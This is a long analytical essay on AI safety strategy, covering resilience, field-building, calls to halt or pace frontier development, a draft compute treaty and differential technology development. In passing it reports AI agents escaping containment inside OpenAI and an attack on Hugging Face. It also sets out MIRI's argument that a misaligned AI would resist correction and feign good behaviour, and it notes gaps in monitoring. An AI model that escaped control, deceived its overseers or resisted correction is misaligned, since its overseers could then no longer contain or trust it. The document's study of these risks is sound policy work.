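Public opinion has already decided one important vote. In 2025 the US Congress considered a moratorium on new state AI laws. Opponents on the populist right, including Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, drew on public hostility to the moratorium, and 99 senators voted to strike it out. Leicht counts this among the few recent political victories for AI safety, but notes that the protest group PauseAI played a very small part compared with Bannon's campaign.

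### Resilience

Evaluation, legislation and protest aim to change how companies build AI, while resilience work prepares society for the AI they do build. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad set of defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience the most neglected part and think it must become central. They have founded a nonprofit, STABL, to study how fast AI progresses, how fast it spreads through society and what holds it back.

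The argument starts from the pace of change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but were still "normal" technologies. They accept that AI will be transformative, but expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the models improve. That delay gives hospitals, power companies and governments time to prepare, provided they use it.

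*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to the infrastructure the United States depends on, and that operators are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. A power company that keeps enough trained staff to run its grid by hand is better protected against a faulty, hacked or malicious model, whichever company made it. It can take this precaution without a developer's permission and without knowing in advance which of these problems it will face.

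This case depends heavily on whether the delays last. Kapoor and colleagues write that many AI chief executives disagree with them and expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles. They have in mind predictions like Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a few years, although he too expects clinical trials and weak institutions to slow things down. If AI could outwit the people defending a power grid, manual controls would achieve little. But even someone who fears that outcome has reason to want better defences against the lesser failures that may come first.

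Resilience is also becoming popular. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that UK searches for the term rose by 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has set aside $25 billion for work of this kind. That much money could end the neglect of this work, but it would also make the people who prepare society for AI dependent on the parent of a company that builds it.

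### Bringing people into the field

All of these methods need skilled people, most of whom must first be trained. Finding and training them is called field-building. Introductory courses teach the main arguments and research problems. Fellowships pair a newcomer with an experienced researcher for a few months. The best known is probably MATS, which Leicht calls a successful career accelerator. Grants let someone retrain, or work on a project alone, until an organisation offers them a job.

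Field-building takes the longest of any outside method to affect companies, because it works only through what the people it trains do later. That is a drawback if AI is speeding up its own development. But researchers are already needed. METR plans to spend its new money on testing monitoring systems, investigating incidents and tracking how far AI improves itself, all of which require researchers.

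The usual complaint is that these programmes supply staff to the companies they are supposed to keep in check. The evidence in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) is mostly what people in the field have told Douglas. He has the impression that fellows prize mentors who work at a frontier company, and he has heard of applicants who want a fellowship mainly as a fast track to a job at one. He has also heard people say that those in Anthropic's own fellowship mostly don't do safety work, and that they are reluctant to say so because they fear antagonising the company.

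Defenders can reply that a fellow who joins a company's safety team is still working on safety, and may have better tools for it. Whether the programme has helped depends on what that person would otherwise have done. Safety gains if an engineer who would have built more capable models tests them for deception instead, even at the same company. But if the engineer would otherwise have gone to METR, the field has lost an independent evaluator. Both engineers now do safety work at a frontier company, so counting graduates "working in AI safety" as successes, or graduates at frontier companies as failures, doesn't distinguish between them.

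Douglas's point about caution still holds despite this reply, because the harm he describes happens before anyone takes a job. A young researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason not to criticise it now. If enough people hold back for that reason, the field loses the willingness to speak out that made outsiders valuable, and gains nothing in return from those the companies never hire.

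### The inside game and the outside game

Douglas extends this complaint to the whole field. People can play an inside game, building trust with a company's staff and looking for compromises, or an outside game, building political pressure and accepting that the company may treat them as opponents. He thinks a good strategy would use both, but that money and status lead too many people to choose the inside game.

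Douglas's main example is Coefficient Giving, which he describes as by far the largest funder of AI safety. He says it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, nearly all of its governance spending goes to the inside game, and its influential chief executive left for Anthropic. He also points to Constellation, an office shared by several safety organisations and people from the companies. As he understands it, Constellation withdrew MIRI's access because MIRI was too committed to the outside game, but this claim is hearsay. The claims about spending, even if accurate, don't show that the money went to the wrong place, because a funder that sincerely thought cooperation worked better would have made the same grants.

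The best reply to Douglas is that outsiders learn a good deal by cooperating. METR could not have found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring without OpenAI's consent, and a group that had spent the year calling for the company's closure probably would not have got it. But the embedded programmes also depended on outside pressure. NPR reports that Altman made his promise after the Hugging Face attack alarmed the public and Anthropic announced a similar plan. OpenAI had more to gain from letting evaluators in once people were angry with it. Outside pressure and inside access helped each other here, which supports Douglas's wish for a mixture but does not show in what proportions.

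Political money also complicates his account. Leicht writes that many employees of frontier companies are about to become rich as their employers go public, and that some will want to spend the money on AI safety policy. Anthropic itself has chosen a political funding vehicle to support. A campaign that uses employees' money to attack the industry in public combines the methods of the outside game with funding from the inside.

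Leicht worries instead that the outside game could go badly wrong if it became a mass movement. A movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, such as Britain leaving the European Union, because members tend to see a change of demand as a betrayal. AI safety has no such demand, because the useful policies keep changing. Members also can't tell whether they are winning, since nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expects people with more popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to big technology companies, to take over the movement.

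Leicht also fears that a failed movement would damage efforts that already work. The senators who rejected the moratorium believed they were hearing from ordinary voters. If opponents could show that wealthy donors had organised the calls, politicians might dismiss even the genuine ones. Experts who negotiate quietly would suffer too, because the public would associate them with the most extreme protesters. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only if people can tell the two apart, and in AI safety they often share funders. He would prefer narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as the youth organisation Encode.

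Campaigners have some good answers. ControlAI has reached more than a hundred lawmakers by talking directly about extinction, without tying it to a more popular cause. The demand to stop building superintelligence may have other problems, but it is simple and doesn't change with each new training method. And opponents allege astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, whether or not anyone builds a movement. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes online critics who accuse people warning about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and argues that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying these critics. If the accusation comes anyway, staying quiet offers less protection than Leicht supposes. But Johnston also admits that many well-funded groups are trying to reach the public with their message about AI risk, which the accusers can cite as evidence.

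In his later essay, *The Flood*, Leicht is friendlier to public campaigning, within limits. He now tells donors who really believe in a pause to fund groups that call for one. But he worries that a handful of organisations with a single strategy make an easy target. In a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, the safety-minded group Public First spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, and its pro-industry rival Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. Bores lost to the favourite, and Leicht thinks the fight frightened other politicians away from AI altogether. He wants many separate groups across the political spectrum, even if they sometimes oppose each other. Defenders of a single coalition answer that passing a law takes concentrated money and a united message. Leicht takes this seriously, but doubts that more money wins contests when the other side can always respond.

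In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, written while he worked at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) attributes the hostility to the AI safety community being "structurally power-seeking", a deeper cause than its tactics. He means that the community tends to do things that increase its own power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students and prefers people who share its concerns for jobs and grants. Other people can't verify its motives, so they judge it by how much power it gains, and they resist. Ngo accepts that achieving anything takes some power. He objects to people believing it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well, because he thinks they will try to control everyone who might spoil the plan, and seek still more control when others resist.

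He recommends doing more work that informs the public or prevents anyone from concentrating power, and giving more weight to whether decision-makers are competent than to whether they already worry about AI. On this view, publishing a report on a model's dangers is safer than campaigning to place allies in government. Field-building looks riskier, especially when it selects people for their beliefs.

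In a later review posted beneath Ngo's essay, the reviewer argues that Ngo underestimated how hard it is to avoid a partisan fight, because American politics polarises almost any issue that becomes prominent. The safety community would therefore have faced hostility however modestly it behaved, in the reviewer's view. Johnston's account of industry groups feeding the backlash supports this view. Ngo's advice is still useful if a fight is coming anyway, because an organisation that has published its methods, its funders and the terms of its access will find it easier to defend itself than one that has relied on private influence.

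## The case for refusing to build

Most outside evaluators and policy researchers assume that companies will keep building more powerful AI. Another group thinks nobody should make frontier systems more capable until there is a reliable way to make them safe. They also think that helping to build these systems is wrong or self-defeating, whatever a person's intentions.

### Two camps

The physicist Max Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divided the field into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable, so they want their own company or country to build it first. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race, because its members fear extinction, loss of control or tyranny.

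In 2023, people from both camps, including Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A 2025 statement divided them by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Tegmark invited the chief executive of every US frontier company to sign, and none did. He found that Camp B tended to want binding standards like those for medicines, while Camp A preferred voluntary commitments. That difference has narrowed now that Amodei wants the government to require outside testing.

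Several readers objected that asking people to pick a side would harden their opinions. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, describes two compatible plans: stopping the race by international agreement, and making superintelligence go well if the race continues. Far more money goes into preparing for a race than into stopping it, so even someone who thinks a halt is unlikely might do more good by supporting one.

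Tegmark's division also combines two questions, whether the world should halt and whether a person should refuse to build in the meantime. One commenter on his post wants global coordination but thinks a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop alone. People who refuse to build therefore need arguments beyond the case for a global halt. They have one about consequences, one about morality and one about politics, and someone can reject any of these and still accept the others.

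### The consequential argument

Every advance in capabilities leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the most pessimistic version of this argument. Developers train a neural network until it behaves well rather than writing its goals into it, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them with a taste for sugar and fat that now harms their health. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goal would resist correction, because being changed or switched off would prevent it from achieving that goal. Tests can't rule out a wrong goal, since a hostile AI would behave well while it was too weak to seize power.

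MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. They think solving alignment could take several generations of researchers. If they are right, it hardly matters which company builds advanced AI first, and a more careful company that joins the competition could easily do more harm by making others hurry than good by being careful.

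Someone who thinks the risk is much lower can still accept the argument, provided that more time would reduce that risk. But under this argument, the harm an engineer does depends on how much their work speeds up the arrival of superintelligence. An engineer who brings it forward by an hour does only a little harm, and might do enough good in other ways to make up for it.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, trace the attack on Hugging Face to May 2026, when agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI. This is good evidence that companies could not contain the models they had. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, and people who favour building can reply that developers learned from these accidents while the damage was still limited. MIRI answers that nobody can learn by trial and error once an error can kill everyone. Miotti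 (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

### The moral argument

The moral argument doesn't depend on how much difference one person makes. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out people's special responsibility for what they themselves do.

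Someone can refuse to work on frontier AI for the same reason. The fact that others may well build it doesn't make it right to help, and the people at risk haven't consented. A commenter on Tegmark's post calls it "grossly immoral" to expose others to extreme risks unnecessarily based on a crude calculation made on their behalf, though the commenter doesn't think that everyone in Camp A is immoral.

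This argument holds only if the risk is large, since drivers also endanger strangers without asking them. Some builders accept that it is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

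Critics can reply that refusing also leads to deaths, from diseases that AI could have cured. The strength of this reply depends on whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Most people think it is, but someone who thinks only outcomes matter will say that George should take the job.

### The political argument

When people who fear extinction work at frontier companies, the companies look responsible, and lawmakers may see less need to stop them. MIRI suspects that much of the industry's alignment work serves as "a fig leaf to ward off regulation". The consequential and moral arguments largely don't apply to safety researchers, but this one applies most strongly to them, because a respected safety team reassures the public in a way that a team of chip specialists does not.

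Working at a company may also keep people quiet. Tegmark reports that an employee of a leading company would have signed the 2025 statement but feared the professional consequences. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests that this reluctance spreads to sincere safety researchers who move in the same circles. An OpenAI employee replied to Tegmark that they knew of no pushback against colleagues who had supported a California AI safety bill. This employee opposed the statement because, in their view, a ban would drive development into secrecy.

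Insiders have also strengthened the call for a law. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed a July 2026 letter asking the US government to help find ways to slow AI down. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the company's alignment science lead agreed with it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. None of these people could have spoken as insiders if everyone worried about AI had refused to join. The political argument holds only if lawmakers would have acted sooner without them, which is hard to test.

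### What they would do instead

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the ability to shut down frontier development quickly, and then halt that development. Governments would have to find the chips, confine advanced work to monitored sites and agree on who gives the order. MIRI hopes the switch will appeal to people who oppose a full ban, because it would also help in smaller emergencies.

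Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

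Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how their owners use them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. A 16-chip cluster would take years to reach the banned threshold.

The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run too small to need monitoring could match one at today's banned threshold. A single discovery can also save years. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation about sevenfold. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors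 could interview them and rely partly on whistleblowers.

Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and then, if necessary, stronger measures to disrupt their work. The restrictions could last for decades. They might end once alignment researchers had a long record of success and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence.

Part of the draft treaty may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains AI that can substantially automate AI research. After that, governments would need more intrusive controls, covering how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, so a treaty signed now might need those controls.

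Individuals can refuse jobs at frontier companies and work on treaty design, verification or alignment elsewhere. Unlike a treaty, refusal doesn't bind anyone else. It can only deprive a company of some skilled people and perhaps some respectability.

### How a halt differs from pacing

A halt keeps capabilities at a fixed level until developers can show that it is safe to go further. Pacing lets capabilities keep rising, but more slowly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level appears in a country or worldwide. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says it means going faster when institutions can cope and slower when they can't. He prefers pacing to a pause, after which he thinks developers would resume in a worse position, but he complains that nobody has worked out how to do it.

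Whether slowing development is enough depends on how long alignment will take. If superintelligence is two years away at full speed, halving the pace gives researchers four years. If they need twenty, developers would have to slow down tenfold, which is close to a halt.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years will be needed, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland's group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

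### Objections to a partial halt

If only careful developers stop, careless ones take the lead. Supporters of a halt mostly agree, which is why they want a worldwide ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. *We're Not Ready*, an essay from 2023, warns that a badly designed law could have a similar effect. If the law relied on developers' honour, those who worried about the risks might leave the field while others raced ahead.

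A partial halt would still slow the followers a little. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

The same objection applies to a person who turns down a job, since the company may hire someone less worried. The objection doesn't weaken the moral argument, because George's refusal didn't depend on what the other chemist would do. The consequential argument holds only if refusals slow the company down, or if a more careful employee would have made little difference.

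A worldwide halt would avoid this problem only as long as nobody cheated. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that governments would find it much harder to monitor algorithmic research than computing power. If the research continued in secret, any chips that escaped control would become more useful each year.

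### Objections to a global halt

Even if every country obeyed, a halt would achieve little unless somebody used the time to make AI safer. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, argued that alignment research would suffer if researchers could test their ideas only on models no more capable than GPT-4. A halt now would leave them with much better models, but they would still need a way to decide when to go further. Carlsmith thinks countries would find it hard to approve each other's next steps without sharing secret algorithms.

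MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could identify the right solutions, because too few experts can judge them and many people have reasons to exaggerate. If so, the scientific agreement needed to end the halt might never come, or might be mistaken. MIRI's remedy is to allow several generations for the field to improve.

Another objection is that computing power would accumulate during a halt, creating an "overhang". If the computing power available to developers doubled every year, the first training run after a five-year halt could be 32 times as large as the last one before the halt. Capabilities might then jump several levels at once, giving researchers no chance to study the models in between.

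*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2024 essay, replies that the overhang argument relies on several doubtful assumptions. One is that AI becomes dangerous only at the level it reaches after the jump, and not at some lower level that developers would have reached without a halt. Another is that the jump would recover all the progress that the halt had prevented. The most disputed is that what researchers learned from studying the models in between would still apply to dangerous ones. MIRI rejects that assumption because an AI that cannot take over may behave quite differently from one that can.

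An overhang is most dangerous if a halt ends suddenly. Governments able to enforce a worldwide limit could also raise it gradually, so that developers couldn't skip the intermediate levels. But the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted lets countries keep their chips, so they could start racing almost at once if it collapsed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories might give the world a decade or more of warning, but they decided against it to preserve the safe uses of existing AI.

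A worldwide halt would also give governments new powers to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument works only for people who expect somebody to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith worries that a halt could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian regimes, but he still sees a strong case for "building the brakes" in case the world needs them.

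Many people doubt that rival powers would agree to a ban. One of Tegmark's commenters complains that advocates of a ban ignore war and great-power rivalry, and leave the hardest part of the treaty for others to work out. Another points to China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring, which by the commenter's rough figures shrank the industry by about 80% even though parents were competing fiercely for an advantage. That suggests a determined government can stop a race at home, but it doesn't show that two governments can trust each other to do so, which is why inspections take up so much of the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

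A long halt would also delay the cures that Amodei hopes for. But someone who shares MIRI's view of the risk should accept that delay, even if they count only people alive today. At a 90% risk, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about 15 years if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and about 26 years if it removes a hundredth.

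## The case for choosing which capabilities come first

Some people who worry about AI find the question of whether to build it too crude. They expect most technologies to arrive sooner or later, so they want to change the order, with protective technologies first and dangerous ones as late as possible. A vaccine, for example, saves far more lives if it exists before a dangerous virus escapes than if it arrives a year later.

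### Bostrom's definition and the assumption behind it

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) named this approach differential technological development. He defined it as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons to come late. He considered an advance neutral if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless responsible countries make it first.

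Bostrom recommended this because he doubted that bans would work. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it doesn't require rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but with self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could be fatal.

He later made a broader claim, which Sandberg discusses in *Differential Technology Development* as the "technology completion conjecture". It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Leonardo da Vinci, for instance, imagined flight by airscrew, and engineers built helicopters a few centuries later. Since "eventually" can mean centuries, the conjecture could be true and still allow a halt that lasts for several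 generations, as MIRI wants. It mainly counts against plans that need a ban to last forever.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) finds Bostrom too dismissive of bans. He compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen thinks public opposition has probably stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, so a technology's commercial potential depends partly on what the public will accept. A monopoly can also hold a technology back. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the US has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen believes a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up.

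Sandberg's history of bans supports both of them. None of the bans Sandberg examined was fully effective, but bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it and when a single authority can enforce the rules. Governments agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. Bans tend to fail when people badly want a technology and can develop it cheaply out of sight. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, but computer code crossed borders too easily. Frontier AI has some features of each. Training needs enormous data centres, but demand is very strong and algorithms travel as easily as encryption code did.

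The order of inventions is easier to influence, because many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World.

It is harder to know which order is best. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help defend the world against nanotechnology. Nielsen doubts that many people would still classify it that way. He points out that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that people's lists depend on which danger the public is discussing. He still finds it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop enough protection against other technologies.

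### A small model

Suppose, for illustration, that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will exist in 5 years, and that adequate safety methods will exist in 6. For one year, the world would have the dangerous capability without adequate protection.

| | Dangerous capability arrives | Adequate safety arrives | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new project | 5 years | 6 years | 1 year |
| Project A speeds up safety by 1.5 years and capability by 0.5 | 4.5 years | 4.5 years | None |
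| Project B speeds up safety by 0.5 years and capability by 1 | 4 years | 5.5 years | 1.5 years |
| A halt delays capability by 1 year and leaves safety work unaffected | 6 years | 6 years | None |

In general, if a project brings safety forward by *s* years and capability forward by *c* years, then

new shortfall = old shortfall − (*s* − *c*)

A project therefore helps if it speeds up safety more than capability. Project A passes this test even though it brings the dangerous capability six months closer. Someone who refused to advance capabilities at all would have to reject it. Project B produces real safety research but leaves the world worse off. Slowing capabilities means a negative *c*, so people who want a halt can accept the same rule. They disagree with Bostrom about whether a halt is feasible.

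The rule fails if danger rises gradually, because then AI does not become dangerous on a single date. A project could bring forward both protection against moderate harms, such as fraud, and a much more serious danger that nobody has a defence against, and measuring the shortfall with one number would obscure this.

Another difficulty is that safety work may need capable AI. If researchers can finish their safety methods only by testing them on the dangerous system for a year, the methods will always be ready a year after the system is, and delaying the system will delay them too. In that case, the useful measures are to shorten the testing or to keep the system contained until researchers have finished.

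The rule also omits everything that happens on a fixed schedule. A project that speeds up safety and capability by a year each leaves the shortfall unchanged but gives legislatures a year less to prepare. Nobody can measure *s* or *c* accurately, and researchers even disagree about whether particular safety techniques make AI more capable.

### How AI changes the cost of safety

The safety tax is the extra cost or delay of building a system safely rather than as fast as possible. If a company spends three months testing a finished model before using it, that delay is a safety tax. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, asks how the tax will change as AI takes over research.

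Progress in AI might affect people's ability to make AI safe, because better AI might help them do research and negotiate treaties. Progress in most other technologies, such as solar panels, doesn't affect people's ability to make those technologies safe. The safety tax, meaning the extra effort needed to make AI safe, rises if AI can automate capabilities research before safety research, and falls if the order is reversed.

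Suppose capabilities and safety researchers each have two years of work left at human speed, so there is no shortfall. If AI makes capabilities research four times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, the capabilities work will take six months and the safety work twelve. That creates a six-month shortfall even though nobody has moved any people or money. If the speedups were reversed, the safety work would finish six months before the capabilities work.

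Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people would have few ways to threaten humanity's survival. They would struggle to gain power of their own or to run a rival AI laboratory, and a system that tried to steer an AI company from within would have to hide its efforts from staff who were looking for them. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, researchers should have much better safety methods, many of them developed by AI.

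In the period between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and mediocre at others. Cotton-Barratt thinks capabilities research is likely to advance faster than safety research because its results are easier to score. An AI doing capabilities research can check whether a new model does better on a test, while safety research often requires judgement about which directions are safer.

The essay presents this picture tentatively, and parts of it look doubtful. The claim that early systems are fairly safe depends on companies watching for trouble, but METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. MIRI would reject the claim that the tax later falls, because it doubts that methods developed on weaker systems will work on dangerous ones. Cotton-Barratt accepts that new kinds of AI could make old methods obsolete, but expects some of the lessons to carry over.

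In a comment on the essay, Will Aldred raised a different doubt. He put the chance at only 30–40% that a superintelligence that did what its developers intended would, by default, be good enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophic philosophical mistake. Cotton-Barratt replied that building a safe successor requires less than that. He said the AI has to predict whether well-informed people would regard the successor's actions as terrible, which is ultimately a question of fact, and developers could train this ability on simpler problems to which they know the answers. He made no promise about harder questions, such as the foundations of ethics.

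If Cotton-Barratt is right, people should use the time before the peak to get AI working on protection and to prepare agreements that would let all companies bear a high tax. How companies divide their computing power also matters a great deal. Anthropic used only a small share of its computing power for safety in the week it measured.

### What to build first

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a paper by the research organisation Forethought, applies the idea to proposals for a single international project that would control all frontier AI. Forethought objects that such a project would block the most helpful AI along with the most dangerous. It proposes giving the project a monopoly only over training runs that are both very large and aimed at AI that can automate AI research, design chips or create other potentially catastrophic technologies, such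 as engineered pathogens. Forethought worries most about automated AI research, because it could make progress too fast for anybody to respond.

Governments could require companies to get permission for every large training run, or only ban them from training large models that significantly advance automated AI research. The first option is more restrictive, but the second is riskier. Forethought thinks governments could enforce either rule, because only a handful of companies can afford such runs and inspectors could test the models regularly during training.

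Forethought suggests that governments pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change. Forecasting systems could warn officials about capabilities that were about to arrive, and policy systems could compare possible responses. Negotiating systems could look for treaties or trades that benefit both sides. Other systems could help people reason about ethical problems or teach decision-makers about new technology. Forethought calls these abilities "artificial wisdom" and suggests encouraging them with grants, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a system that meets a set standard. A country might even want its rivals to have some of these tools, since a system that finds mutually beneficial treaties is useful to both parties.

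Safety research is a high priority under Cotton-Barratt's argument, but it is not on Forethought's list. The two proposals are hard to combine because automated safety research is a kind of AI research. A model that can design, run and interpret an experiment on deception can probably do the same for an experiment on making the next model more capable. Forethought's limit may also come too late, since Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research.

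In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, Vitalik Buterin proposed "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, although the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential". He wants to speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air to stop disease from spreading. He also wants people to be able to use them without giving a central authority more power, which fits his later objection to plans that trust a few well-meaning AI companies. Bostrom's 2002 list, by contrast, included surveillance because it could help governments enforce necessary rules. Nielsen, however, expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

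Some protective technologies don't need help from people who worry about AI. After three Comet jet airliners crashed in their first year of service, other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when the danger to customers is obvious and immediate, but badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on somebody else. Customers will pay for a coding assistant that doesn't delete their files, but they can't buy a lower chance of human extinction. Someone deciding what to build could therefore do more good by choosing protection that customers won't pay for.

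### Moonshot and the hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to hold back one dangerous ability, hacking, in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model otherwise close to the frontier. It was about to publish the model's weights, which would allow anyone to run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. Moonshot found that the model had become better at hacking as training continued, partly because of security material in its general data and partly because of security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

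Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives a program, its source code and a short hint, and has to write an attack that allows it to run arbitrary code. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

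The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. However, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own figures it succeeded, because the best closed models remain ahead. The cuts also moved Kimi from above to below an open model from its rival DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker who wanted a better open model could therefore use DeepSeek's.

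Kimi was still good at hacking. According to the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the released version matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched in June and kept under restricted access. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi took over a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. It refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and the simulated networks had no human defenders. Measuring how much the cuts achieved would require running the same test on the version without them.

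The institute estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use this time to find and fix flaws before everybody has the same tools. If all open developers made cuts like Moonshot's, the delay might grow a little. But people who have a model's weights can train it further on the missing material. Forethought names this as a risk of its own proposal, and nobody can recall a model once it is published.

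### The dispute over code-breaking research

Encryption keeps bank payments and private messages secret. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

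On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the new standards use different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses of older encryption.

Accounts differ on whether the agency also tried to stop the research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to pause and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA has since disputed such reports. On 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from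 using Claude to work on breaking encryption, Martin reports.

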